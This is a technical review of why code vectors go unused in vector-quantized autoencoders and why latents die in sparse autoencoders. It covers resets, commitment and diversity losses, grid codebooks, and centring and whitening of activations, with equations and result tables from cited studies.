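With immediate quantization, enlarging the codebook from 4,096 to 8,192 vectors made the sound worse, but after a warm-up, each enlargement improved it. The warm-up slightly lowered sound quality at 4,096 vectors, where the ordinary model already used its whole codebook.

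### Replacing idle entries

Dictionary learning had a rule for replacing idle entries long before neural codebooks did. K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, alternates between finding a sparse code for every training signal and improving the dictionary's columns, called atoms, one at a time. If too few signals use an atom, K-SVD replaces it with the signal that the dictionary currently represents worst, rescaled to unit length. It does the same to one of any two atoms that point in nearly the same direction. A measure of utilization would not detect these duplicates if both were in use.

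Codebook resets mostly draw the new position at random. Jukebox, OpenAI's music generator from 2020, and SoundStream both replace a dead code vector with a randomly sampled one, as *Soft Convex Quantization* (2023) describes. The sample is an encoder output from the current batch, so the vector lands where the data are now. In 2023, Zheng and Vedaldi's CVQ-VAE replaced the sudden reset with a graded pull,

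$$c_k\leftarrow(1-\alpha_k)\,c_k+\alpha_k\,a_k ,$$

where the anchor $a_k$ is an encoder output and the weight $\alpha_k$ depends on recent use. It is close to 1 for an idle vector, which jumps to its anchor, and close to 0 for a busy one, which stays where it is.

Vali and colleagues instead replace unused vectors with slightly shifted copies of used ones, choosing each used vector with probability proportional to its share of the inputs. In the image experiments, they did this every 100 steps early in training and every 500 steps later, and stopped 1,000 steps before the end. Codebook use rose faster than under an older rule that chose among the used vectors with equal probability, and the images were slightly better.

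These rules differ in how often they fix the unused centre at 40 in the six-point example, where the other two centres rest at 0.5 and 15.5. K-SVD's criterion moves the unused centre to 10 or 21, the points with the largest errors, and k-means then finds the best solution. Moving it to a random data point works four times out of six. It fails at 0 or 1 because the centre then only splits a pair that already had its own centre. Copying a used centre works if the copied centre is the overloaded one at 15.5, which happens half the time with equal probabilities and two thirds of the time with probabilities proportional to use.

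K-SVD's criterion has an advantage here because the six points contain no errors. In noisy data, the worst-represented point it selects may be corrupted. Copying heavily used code vectors favours regions with many inputs and seldom reaches a rare group that has no code vector nearby. That suits compression when the goal is a low average error, but it does little for coverage.

Reyhanian and Wiskott tested resets on ImageNet photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. If a code vector received too few inputs over ten batches, they moved it to an average of recent encoder outputs. They tried cut-offs from one to five inputs, and a cut-off of two worked best. Resets lowered the reconstruction error and spread the inputs more evenly over the codebook, both in a model with one grid of codes and in a hierarchical model with a fine and a coarse grid.

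They then reduced the code vectors from 64 to 16 dimensions and quadrupled their number, to keep codebook size times dimension constant. This lowered the error further. Their other runs suggest that most of the improvement came from the extra vectors. In the single-grid model, increasing the number of eight-dimensional vectors from 2,048 to 8,192 raised PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy, from 34.5 to 35.3 decibels. Reducing the dimension from 64 to 16 with 8,192 vectors raised it only from 35.2 to 35.3.

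The single-grid model nearly caught up with the hierarchical model once its codebook was fully used, so Reyhanian and Wiskott conclude that the advantage of hierarchical models came largely from better codebook use. The hierarchical model stayed 0.3 to 0.5 decibels ahead in every pairing, but it used more bits. When each model has 8,192 code vectors in total, the hierarchical model's two grids take 61,440 bits per image, compared with 53,248 for the single grid.

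Resets help some update rules more than others. Vali and colleagues gave six methods codebooks that fitted the encoder's outputs well, then removed the resets. Image quality fell for the ordinary straight-through method and two others, but hardly changed for moving averages or for their own method. Resets also do not prevent every failure. In the same group's speech experiments, a moving-average codebook with resets produced unintelligible speech with 1,024 vectors (PESQ 1.03) but normal results with 2,048 (1.55).

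### What the commitment loss does

Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues removed the commitment loss from an image model, VQGAN, which they trained on 20,000 ImageNet pictures. They tested this on both the plain quantizer and one with k-means initialization, moving-average updates and resets. Each cell of the table gives utilization and rFID, the image error measure from the last section.

| Codebook size | Plain, with the loss | Plain, without | Resets, with the loss | Resets, without |
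|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 82.7%, 87.8 | 3.7%, 161.4 | 100%, 74.2 | 99.8%, 78.0 |
| 16,384 | 8.0%, 81.0 | 0.3%, 300.1 | 99.9%, 69.7 | 99.8%, 61.3 |
| 65,536 | 2.2%, 83.6 | 0.0%, 368.2 | 47.0%, 67.9 | 98.6%, 54.5 |

In the plain quantizer, only the loss keeps the encoder's outputs near the code vectors. Removing it left almost the whole codebook unused and ruined the reconstructed images. Resets can move unused vectors to the encoder's outputs, and with them, removing the loss did much less harm. Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues conclude that removing the loss makes reconstruction worse on balance, but in their results this is true only for the smallest codebook. Reconstruction improved with 16,384 and 65,536 vectors, and utilization doubled in the largest codebook.

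The commitment loss cannot revive an idle vector by itself. It contains only the selected code vector, and its gradient goes only to the encoder, pulling the output straight toward that vector. Cells are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a cell stays inside it, so an output moving straight toward its own code vector never enters another cell. In the six-point example, the loss would pull the points 20 and 21 toward the centre at 15.5 and away from the idle one at 40. Because all inputs share the encoder's parameters, an update for one input can still push another input's output into a different cell, but nothing directs that push toward idle vectors.

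The codebook loss moves only code vectors that already have inputs assigned to them, so it does not prevent collapse by itself, as *Pushing Toward the Simplex Vertices* (2025) notes.

### Moving averages and diversity terms

Many models replace the codebook loss with moving averages. For each code vector, the algorithm keeps a running count $h_k$ of its inputs and a running sum $g_k$ of their encoder outputs. After every batch, in which $n_k$ inputs select the vector, it computes

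$$h_k\leftarrow\gamma h_k+(1-\gamma)n_k,\qquad g_k\leftarrow\gamma g_k+(1-\gamma)\!\!\sum_{z\,:\,q(z)=k}\!\! z,\qquad c_k=\frac{g_k}{h_k}.$$

The code vector is thus a weighted mean of its recent inputs, and the decay rate $\gamma$, often 0.99, sets how quickly the weight of old inputs falls. If no input in a batch selects the vector, $n_k$ and the new sum are zero, so $g_k$ and $h_k$ shrink by the same factor. Their ratio, and therefore the vector, does not change. A reset rule can still use the running count to find idle vectors. At $\gamma=0.99$, the count halves about every 69 batches without an input.

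In experiments, moving averages raised utilization several-fold but left most of a large codebook unused. *VAEVQ* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models with 16,384 code vectors, trained on ImageNet and on brain scans. On ImageNet, moving averages raised utilization from 7.2 to 25.6 per cent and lowered rFID from 8.02 to 6.36. On the brain scans, utilization rose from 3.4 to 18.1 per cent and rFID fell from 10.47 to 9.35. *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that utilization rose from 1.4 to only 4.5 per cent with 65,536 vectors.

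Yang and colleagues got much better results by adding noise. Their encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each position in the image, and the quantizer receives a random sample from that distribution. An input near the border between two code vectors can therefore select different ones on different passes, so more of them can be trained. The decoder also learns to rebuild the image from the unquantized sample. This change alone lowered rFID on ImageNet from 8.02 to 2.84. The full method, which also matches the codebook's distribution to a Gaussian, reached 1.14 and used 99.9 per cent of the codebook.

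Another approach is to add a loss that rewards even use. Counting which vector each input selects does not work for this purpose, because a small movement of an idle vector normally changes no input's choice and the count has no useful derivative. *Efficient Video Face Enhancement with Enhanced Spatial-Temporal Consistency* (2024) criticizes an earlier method for using such counts and adds up similarity scores instead. A typical soft version gives input $i$ a weight for every code vector and averages the weights over $N$ inputs:

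$$\pi_{ik}=\frac{\exp(-\|z_i-c_k\|^2/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(-\|z_i-c_j\|^2/\tau)},\qquad \bar p_k=\frac1N\sum_i\pi_{ik}.$$

Training then rewards high entropy, $-\sum_k\bar p_k\log\bar p_k$, which is largest when all the averages are equal. The gradient now reaches idle vectors, but it shrinks quickly with distance. With $\tau=1$, the point 21 in the six-point example gives the centre at 40 about $e^{-331}$ times the weight of the centre at 15.5.

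The average weights across code vectors can be equal even when no input clearly favors one vector. With two inputs and two code vectors, the averages are equal if each input gives all its weight to a different vector, but also if both inputs split their weight equally. *Pushing Toward the Simplex Vertices* makes this objection to losses based on perplexity. The difference matters once the model has to pick a single vector. The image generator DALL-E used soft, random selection to keep most of its codebook active in training, but according to Zhu and colleagues, it used only a small part of the codebook afterwards.

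Using all code vectors equally often is also a doubtful goal when some kinds of input are rarer than others. If one input in a hundred belongs to a rare group, that group gets about a hundredth of the code vectors, however much its members vary.

### Shared parameters and fixed grids

Zhu and colleagues compared repairs that change how the model represents its codebook. They trained every quantizer in the same network for 50 epochs on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. Each codebook had 65,536 entries, except FSQ's, which had 64,000.

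| Quantizer | Dimensions | In use | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VQGAN | 128 | 1.4% | 3.74 |
| Moving averages | 128 | 4.5% | 3.23 |
| VQGAN-FC | 128 | 1.4% | 5.33 |
| VQGAN-FC | 8 | 100% | 2.63 |
| FSQ | 6 | 100% | 2.80 |
| LFQ | 16 | 100% | 2.88 |
| VQGAN-LC | 768 | 100% | 2.40 |
| SimVQ | 128 | 100% | 2.24 |

(The published table gives the dimensions of FSQ and LFQ the wrong way round.)

VQGAN-FC scales all vectors to unit length and normally projects them to eight dimensions first. The two VQGAN-FC rows differ only in the projection, so the projection accounts for the entire rise from 1.4 to 100 per cent. In a space of few dimensions, a random set of code vectors leaves fewer large gaps, so more of them start with an input nearby. The projection matters much less when something else keeps the vectors in use. When Reyhanian and Wiskott used a data-based start and resets, they gained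 only 0.2 decibels by going from 128 dimensions to eight, and quality dropped sharply below eight.

VQGAN-LC takes its codebook from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. It uses every code vector without learning them individually, but the quality depends on how well CLIP's features suit the data. In results that Zhu and colleagues quote, doubling the codebook from 100,000 to 200,000 vectors changed rFID from 2.62 to 2.66. In Yang and colleagues' tests on brain scans, VQGAN-LC had an rFID of 9.78, worse than the 9.35 of simple moving averages.

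SimVQ, the method of Zhu and colleagues, fills a table with random vectors $r_k$, freezes it, and learns one square matrix $W$ that turns them into code vectors, $c_k=r_kW$. When an input $z$ selects vector $k$, a gradient step on $\|z-r_kW\|^2$ with step size $\eta$ changes $W$, and with it every other code vector:

$$\Delta c_j = 2\eta\,(r_j\cdot r_k)\,(z-c_k).$$

In 128 dimensions, the product $r_j\cdot r_k$ of two random vectors is typically about 9 per cent of $r_k\cdot r_k$ and is as often negative as positive. A single step therefore moves about half of the idle vectors away from the input rather than toward it. The codebook stays in use because many inputs together stretch and rotate the whole cloud of code vectors until it roughly matches the cloud of encoder outputs.

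This leaves little freedom to place individual vectors, since $W$ has 16,384 adjustable numbers and an ordinary codebook of this size has about 8.4 million. But the extra freedom of an ordinary codebook helps little if most of its vectors are never updated. SimVQ still had the best rFID in the table, and its rFID improved with codebook size, from 3.67 at 1,024 vectors to 1.99 at 262,144.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the random vectors must stay frozen. In their demonstration with ten points in two dimensions, training both factors left most points almost where they started. But on ImageNet, training both still gave full codebook use, with an rFID of 2.31, compared with 2.24 when the vectors were frozen. Drawing the frozen vectors from a uniform distribution instead of a Gaussian also gave 2.31, so freezing affected rFID no more than the choice of distribution did.

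Finite scalar quantization (FSQ) and lookup-free quantization (LFQ) have no learned code vectors. FSQ rounds each coordinate of the encoder's output to one of a few fixed levels. In the comparison, three coordinates had eight levels and three had five, which makes $8^3\times5^3=64{,}000$ combinations. LFQ allows only two levels per coordinate, so 16 coordinates give 65,536 combinations. Because the entries are fixed, they don't need updating as the encoder changes. An entry can still go unused, but the encoder can learn to send outputs to it.

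The drawback of a grid codebook is that its entries can't be placed independently. Suppose there are four inputs on a diagonal, at (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). Four free code vectors can match them exactly. A grid with two levels per coordinate also has four entries, but the best such grid has levels at 0.5 and 2.5. Two of its entries lie off the diagonal and have no inputs assigned to them, and every input has a squared error of 0.5. An encoder in training could rearrange its outputs to suit the grid, but this isn't possible when the inputs are fixed.

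Fang and colleagues make the general argument that every grid is also a possible free codebook, so the best free codebook has no more distortion than the best grid with as many entries. The comparison is only fair if both quantizers receive the same inputs, because doubling the scale of the inputs quadruples the squared error. Early experiments often favoured grids despite this argument, because free codebooks collapsed. When Fang and colleagues controlled for inputs and codebook size, recent free codebooks had the lowest distortion and gave the best images.

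### Full use in a few dimensions

The five quantizers that used their whole codebook in the ImageNet comparison still varied in rFID, from 2.24 to 2.88. The shape of the codebook is one cause of poor quality at full use. Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues measure it by the effective dimension, the smallest number of perpendicular directions that contain 99 per cent of the variance. With 4,096 code vectors, all in use, WavTokenizer had an effective dimension of four out of a possible 512.

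Their explanation begins with how a quantizer spends a limited number of bits. They replace the codebook with the best possible noisy channel carrying $R=\log_2K$ bits, and assume Gaussian encoder outputs with variance $\lambda_j$ along direction $j$. A threshold $D^*$, called the water level, then solves

$$\sum_j\tfrac12\log_2^+\!\frac{\lambda_j}{D^*}=R ,$$

where $\log_2^+$ means that negative logarithms count as zero. Any direction with a variance below $D^*$ receives no bits, and the channel replaces its value with zero.

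For example, 16 code vectors provide four bits. If the variances are 64, 16 and 1, the water level is 2, and the channel drops the third direction. Two inputs that differ only in that direction get the same code, so a fully used codebook can still lack an entry for a property that varies along it. If the third variance were 16, the water level would be 4 and the channel would keep all three directions.

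An autoencoder learns directions of high variance first. In the simplified linear model that the group analyses, the time to learn a direction is inversely proportional to its variance in the data. If quantization starts early, the slower directions are still weak in the encoder's output and fall below the water level. Write $u$ for the encoder's scaling of such a direction, $v$ for the decoder's, and $\sigma^2$ for its variance in the data. Their rates of change are then

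$$\dot u=2\sigma^2(v-\beta u),\qquad \dot v=0 .$$

The decoder learns nothing about the direction because it always receives zero. The copied gradient strengthens the direction in the encoder, while the commitment loss weakens it. With $\beta=1$ and $u=v$, the two cancel exactly and the direction never recovers. At the more usual $\beta=0.25$, $u$ can instead grow to four times $v$, which multiplies the direction's variance by 16, but a very weak direction may still remain below the water level.

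A warm-up gives the weaker directions time to grow before the quantizer starts. The next table shows its effect on the image model. Every run used a k-means start and resets and had 100,000 steps in total, so a longer warm-up left fewer steps for training with the quantizer.

| Warm-up steps | 1,024 vectors: in use | Dimensions | rFID | 65,536 vectors: in use | Dimensions | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
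| 0 | 100% | 3 | 74.2 | 47.0% | 5 | 67.9 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 5 | 69.1 | 98.4% | 5 | 52.6 |
| 20,000 | 100% | 11 | 60.9 | 97.6% | 14 | 47.4 |
| 40,000 | 100% | 19 | 61.3 | 97.0% | 18 | 43.9 |

In the large codebook, the first 1,000 steps doubled utilization and lowered rFID by 15.3 without raising the effective dimension. The next 39,000 steps left utilization almost unchanged, raised the effective dimension from 5 to 18, and lowered rFID by another 8.7. Both kinds of collapse therefore seem to have reduced quality, and at this size low utilization may have reduced it more.

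More dimensions do not always improve rFID. In the small codebook, going from 11 to 19 dimensions made no difference. The run with resets but no commitment loss reached 22 dimensions at that size, but its rFID of 78.0 was worse than the three-dimensional codebook's 74.2. This fits the theory that a codebook with few bits can describe only a few directions well. The theory also helps forecast the effective dimension of the finished codebook. In all 24 combinations of warm-up length and codebook size, the effective dimension was lower than the number of directions above the water level before quantization.

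SimVQ showed a similar narrowing. Zhu and colleagues found that the rank of $W$, the number of independent directions it can produce, fell during training even though every code vector stayed in use. The rank fell further with a codebook of 262,144 vectors than with one of 65,536. They took this as a sign that the model was adjusting its dimension efficiently, and the larger codebook did give better images. It is an open question whether more directions would have improved the images further.

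*Unveiling And Addressing Dimensional Collapse In Vector Quantization Models Via Codebook Regularization* (ICML 2026) also finds that fully used codebooks shrink into few dimensions because quantization suppresses directions of low variance. The paper adds a loss on the codebook to restore those directions. Unlike a warm-up, which has to come before quantization, this loss can act during it. It improved both reconstructions and the output of image generators trained on the codes.

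## Why latents die in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can lose most of its latents even though its inputs normally stay fixed during training. Simon and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with the same architecture, settings and auxiliary losses on GPT-2, an early language model, and AlphaFold3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72 per cent did on AlphaFold3. In ESM3, a protein model, over 80 per cent of latents were dead in early layers and under 20 per cent in later ones.

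*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the usual explanations for dead latents: poor initialization, too strong a sparsity penalty, and a few latents that learn the common patterns early, leaving nothing for the rest to represent. Since the same settings worked on one layer and failed on another, Simon and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations. They found that most latents in the worst layers were dead before the first training step, although they had expected unusual activations to disrupt training gradually.

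### A constant shift and a varying signal

In these layers, a few dimensions hold a large value that hardly changes from token to token. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. When training starts, the offsets $b$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are zero, and each latent's encoder weights are a random vector $w_i$ of length one. If a latent's weight on the large dimension is −0.01, that dimension adds −10 to its pre-activation, the value that goes into ReLU. The other dimensions add a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, which is practically never enough to bring the total above zero, so the latent never fires. For the same reason, a latent with a weight of +0.01 fires on every token.

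In general, if $\mu$ is the mean activation, the pre-activation at the start is

$$w_i\cdot x=\underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}}+\underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}} .$$

The shift is the same for all tokens, and only the signal depends on the token. Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by the ratio

$$\gamma=\frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. In their examples, $\gamma$ is below 1 for GPT-2 and about 15 for AlphaFold3.

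### Two routes to death

A latent is dead-by-ReLU if its shift is so negative that no token brings its pre-activation above zero. In a TopK autoencoder, a latent is dead-by-TopK if its pre-activation is sometimes positive but never among the $k$ largest.

Simon and colleagues derive the share of each from $\gamma$. In $d$ dimensions, a random vector of length one has a dot product with a fixed vector $v$ that is roughly Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation $\|v\|/\sqrt d$. The shifts therefore vary between latents with standard deviation $\|\mu\|/\sqrt d$, and a latent's signal varies between tokens with a standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt d$. Among $N$ tokens, the largest signal is about $C=\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A latent is dead-by-ReLU if even this signal cannot cancel its shift, that is, if the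 shift is below $-C\|\sigma\|/\sqrt d$. The share of latents with such a shift is

$$P(\text{dead-by-ReLU})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The number of dimensions cancels out. With 100,000 tokens, $C$ is 4.26, and the formula predicts that 30 per cent of latents never fire at $\gamma=8$ and 39 per cent at $\gamma=15$. This share cannot exceed 50 per cent, because half of all random directions point away from the mean. By symmetry, as many latents fire on every token as never fire, so at $\gamma=15$ only about 22 per cent fire on some tokens but not others. The sample size matters little. At $\gamma=8$, the predicted share that never fires is 32 per cent for 10,000 tokens and 28 per cent for a million.

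In a TopK autoencoder, a latent has to beat its competitors as well as zero. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts largely decide the ranking, so the bar is about the same for every token. It is the shift that only $k$ of the $n$ latents exceed, which lies $t_k=\Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$ standard deviations above the average. Replacing zero with this bar in the derivation gives

$$P(\text{never in the top }k)\approx\Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

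With 64 active latents out of 8,192, $t_k$ is 2.42, and the formula gives a dead share of 97 per cent at $\gamma=8$ and 98 per cent at $\gamma=15$. These figures include the latents that ReLU keeps at zero. At $\gamma=8$, about 30 per cent of all latents are never positive, and another 67 per cent are sometimes positive but never among the 64 largest. In the limit of large $\gamma$, the same 64 latents are active on every token and the other 99.2 per cent are dead.

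### The test on 454 layers

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on artificial data with 100 true features in 50 dimensions, adding a constant to one dimension. Latent deaths rose steadily with $\gamma$. The ReLU formula matched them closely, and the TopK formula did so once $\gamma$ exceeded about 3. Changing the spread of the data instead of the constant gave the same curves, so deaths depend on the ratio of the two.

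They then measured $\gamma$ and the initial death rate in 454 layers of 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation was 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU and 0.89 for dead-by-TopK, with no parameters fitted to the data. $\gamma$ therefore orders the layers well, but the predicted rates can be too high. At layer 24 of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, the TopK formula predicts 97 per cent, while the measured rate was 83 per cent. One reason is that the derivation assumes Gaussian signals. In layer 29 of the same model, the largest signal in 100,000 samples was typically 8 standard deviations, nearly twice what a Gaussian would give and large enough to activate many latents that the formula predicts are dead.

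The result also depends on rescaling all tokens to a common size before computing $\gamma$. Without this step, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B was −0.61. The rescaling is justified because multiplying a token's activations by a positive number does not change which latents rank highest at the start.

The study mostly covers TopK autoencoders and the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Only 87 of the 454 layers come from language models, and none of those models has more than about 410 million parameters. Layers of the same model also tend to resemble each other, so the 454 layers amount to fewer than 454 independent observations.

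### Why training revives some latents and not others

A dead latent receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it can revive only if something else changes. Simon and colleagues tested this on artificial data with $\gamma=20$. Dead-by-TopK latents revived within about 200,000 steps, even when the offset $b$ was frozen. The activations of the live latents that had always been in the top $k$ gradually fell, which let others in.

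Dead-by-ReLU latents never revived while $b$ was frozen. In normal training they recovered slowly, as $b$ approached the mean $\mu$ and subtracting $b$ removed the shift. For $\gamma$ up to 5, $b$ reached about 99 per cent of $\mu$ within 200,000 steps. After two million steps, it had reached 90 per cent for $\gamma = 20$ and 50 to 70 per cent for $\gamma$ of 30 or more.

The offset $b$ learns slowly because its gradient does not grow with the input, whereas the gradients of the encoder weights do. The live latents learn to reproduce the mean first, so little error remains to move $b$ further. With all the weights frozen, $b$ reached 99 per cent of the mean in about 120,000 steps, but when the weights were also trained, it reached only 87 per cent after a million steps.

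So $\gamma$ predicts how many latents start out dead, while recovery time also depends on the length of $\mu$ itself. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and start with about 98 per cent of latents dead. The mean of AlphaFold3's activations is about 160 times as long, however. After equal training, AlphaFold3 still had 98 per cent dead, while the ESM3 layer was down to 83 per cent. (The 72 per cent quoted earlier for AlphaFold3 comes from training with auxiliary losses.)

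Training also creates new dead latents. When the winning latents lower their activations, some drop below zero and become dead-by-ReLU. At $\gamma=14$, the dead-by-TopK share fell by 52 percentage points during this phase, while the dead-by-ReLU share rose by 15. At $\gamma=30$, the dead-by-TopK share fell by 32 points and the dead-by-ReLU share rose by 31, so the total hardly changed.

AuxK, the auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on the remaining error, can help only with these new deaths. It also applies ReLU, so it sends no gradient to a latent with a negative pre-activation. But it reaches latents whose pre-activations are positive and outside the top $k$, and keeps them from falling below zero. On the artificial data this worked up to a $\gamma$ of about 20 and failed at 30. AuxK did not make $b$ learn faster, so it could not revive latents that were dead-by-ReLU from the start.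 The paper's introduction says AuxK speeds up revival from dead-by-TopK, but in its experiments revival took about as long with AuxK as without.

### Centring the activations

If the mean causes these deaths, subtracting it should prevent them. Simon and colleagues subtracted it by setting $b$ to the centre of the activations before training, which adds no computation at run time. The initial death rate fell from 83 per cent to nearly zero on ESM3, and from 98 to under 5 per cent on AlphaFold3. It changed little on GPT-2, as expected from that model's low $\gamma$.

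In four of the 19 models, the arithmetic mean is a poor estimate of the centre because a few tokens with enormous activations pull it away from the other tokens. In one layer of DINOv3-B, a smaller vision model, subtracting the arithmetic mean raised the death rate from 58 to 92 per cent. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all tokens, lowered it to zero.

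Simon and colleagues tested whether the extra live latents were useful by counting how many of 187 biological concepts had a latent that predicted them with an F1 score above 0.7. All these dictionaries came from layer 24 of ESM3 and used 16 active latents at a time.

| Latents | Concepts found without centring | Concepts found with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
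| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred dictionary with 2,048 latents found 100 of 187 concepts, while an uncentred one four times as large found 73. Even the largest centred dictionary missed 60. The list also made success more likely, because it included only those concepts, out of 833 candidates, that had already scored above 0.3 in a related protein model.

Reducing the number of dead latents did not always improve coverage. Rescaling each token's activations, another common preprocessing step, reduced the share of dead latents in this ESM3 layer from about 75 to 20 per cent, but the dictionary found fewer concepts than the one trained on unprocessed activations. In JumpReLU autoencoders, where each latent has a learned threshold, centring eliminated dead latents on AlphaFold3, but more than 640 latents were then active at once, ten times the target, so the dictionary was no longer sparse as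 intended.

### Too little variation in most directions

Centring did not keep most latents alive on Evo1, a model of DNA. It reduced the share that were dead initially from 96 to 73 per cent, but about 58 per cent were still dead after training. Four of the 4,096 principal components contain 99 per cent of the variance of Evo1's activations. Latents aligned with these components have pre-activations that vary widely, so they are repeatedly among the top $k$. A latent that follows the same pattern with less variation peaks at the same time and never ranks above them.

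Effective rank measures how evenly the variance is spread across the principal components. It uses the formula for codebook perplexity, with each component's share of the variance in place of each code vector's share of the inputs. The next table shows several models, each at the layer where centring left the most dead latents. The last three columns give the percentage of latents that never reached the top 64 at initialization.

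| Model and layer | Effective rank, % of dimensions | Untreated | Centred | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1, 14 | 0.07 | 95.9 | 73.0 | 0 |
| DINOv2-L, 1 | 1.30 | 55.8 | 2.3 | 0 |
| ESM3, 1 | 1.44 | 98.9 | 20.8 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 4 | 1.80 | 61.4 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaFold3 | 8.13 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| GPT-2, 11 | 45.53 | 32.7 | 0 | 0 |

Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2 per cent of the dimensions, because centring alone then leaves many latents dead. In their own results, however, DINOv2-L and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are below that threshold and needed only centring, so counting the dead latents after centring is safer than relying on the threshold.

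Whitening replaces each activation $x$ with $\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, so that every direction has the same variance. As Simon and colleagues increased the strength of whitening on Evo1's activations, the share of dead latents fell steadily and reached zero a little over halfway to full whitening. This is good evidence that uneven variance caused the deaths. Scaling each coordinate separately only reduced the share from 73 to 49 per cent, because the variance was concentrated in combinations of coordinates.

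Whitening also changes what the autoencoder learns, because an error in a low-variance direction then counts as much as one in a direction that had 1,000 times the variance before whitening. Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, see this as an advantage because training no longer favours high-variance directions. According to Simon and colleagues, Saraswatula and Klindt also found that whitening improved feature quality on a standard benchmark. The reweighting could help the autoencoder learn features in low-variance directions, but if those directions are mostly noise, some latents would end up representing noise.

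### Attention outputs and Active Subspace Initialization

A milder version of the problem is common in language models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, have an effective rank of about 60 per cent of their dimensions, compared with about 90 per cent for the residual stream. They compute effective rank from standard deviations instead of variances, which gives higher values for the same data, so their figures are not comparable with those in the last table. The table below shows the percentage of dead latents in dictionaries of 32,768 latents that they trained on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions.

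| Activations | Effective rank | 32 active latents | 64 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention | 2,351 | 90.3 | 75.7 | 57.0 |
| Layer 7, residual | 3,664 | 6.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Layer 15, attention | 2,506 | 79.9 | 54.7 | 25.6 |
| Layer 15, residual | 3,611 | 45.7 | 8.0 | 0.1 |
| Layer 23, attention | 2,654 | 70.5 | 56.7 | 39.0 |
| Layer 23, residual | 3,634 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

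Attention outputs always had more dead latents than the residual stream of the same layer, but effective rank explains little of the variation within the residual stream. With 32 active latents, 45.7 per cent of latents were dead in layer 15 and only 0.3 per cent in layer 23, although the two layers have almost equal effective ranks. Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation but not yet a causal mechanism.

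Active Subspace Initialization reduces the number of dead latents without changing the data. It projects each latent's random starting direction onto the principal components with the most variance, usually the top 768. With 50 active latents on layer 15's attention output, it reduced the number of dead latents from about 16,100 to 4. This kept half the dictionary from dying but lowered the reconstruction error by only 5 per cent. Projecting onto a random subspace made all the results worse, so the choice of directions matters.

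This method's success does not prove that low rank was the only cause of dead latents. The autoencoders started with both offsets at zero and did not subtract the mean, so shifts may have killed some latents too. The projection also removes any part of the shift outside the chosen directions. Comparing it with mean-centring on the same attention outputs would help separate the two causes.

It is also unclear what, if anything, either kind of dictionary misses in the directions with little variance. Wang and colleagues found no live latent closely aligned with those directions, with or without their method. They suggest that either the signals there are too weak to learn or no complete feature lies there. If the signals are too weak, the dictionary would lack latents for the features in those directions even if every latent were alive.

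On Evo1, the method worked only when it used one or two principal components. All 8,192 latents then start on a line or in a plane, which keeps them from dying but defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

### Correlated directions

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, instead attribute dead latents to strong correlations between dictionary directions. When directions are strongly correlated, a small change in the input can greatly change which latents give the best sparse code. A one-pass encoder cannot learn such an unstable mapping well, so many latents stay unused. They tested this on artificial data by giving all the true directions a shared component. Few latents died without the shared component, but when it was strong, a TopK autoencoder with 16 active latents lost 97.7 per cent of its latents, compared with 40.9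 per cent for their own method.

This test does not rule out the causes described by Simon and colleagues. The shared component gives the data a large mean if the feature strengths are all positive, and puts about 90 per cent of the variance in a single direction if they can have either sign. Either effect could kill latents even if the encoder handled correlated directions well.

On Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents and about 128 of them active, the new method reduced dead latents from 80.3 to 39.3 per cent. Explained variance also fell, from 0.656 to 0.469. The method combines a squared penalty on activations with a sparsity penalty that varies between latents. Chaudhry and colleagues say frequently active latents get the larger sparsity penalty, but their formula gives it to the rarely active ones, so it is unclear which part of the method keeps latents alive. They also think some of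 the remaining dead latents are inactive because training ended before a suitable input appeared.

### Deaths that begin during training

Latents that start out alive can also die during training. Simon and colleagues trained a centred ReLU autoencoder on Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, with all its latents initially alive. About 80 per cent died under the strongest sparsity penalty they tried.

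In the widest dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained, most latents fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. Neel Nanda's replication found that the encoder weights of such latents all pointed in nearly the same direction, while their decoder directions looked random. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) suggests that these latents had never learned a useful decoder direction, so whenever one fired, training with a sparsity penalty pushed its activation down and shrank most of its weights toward zero.

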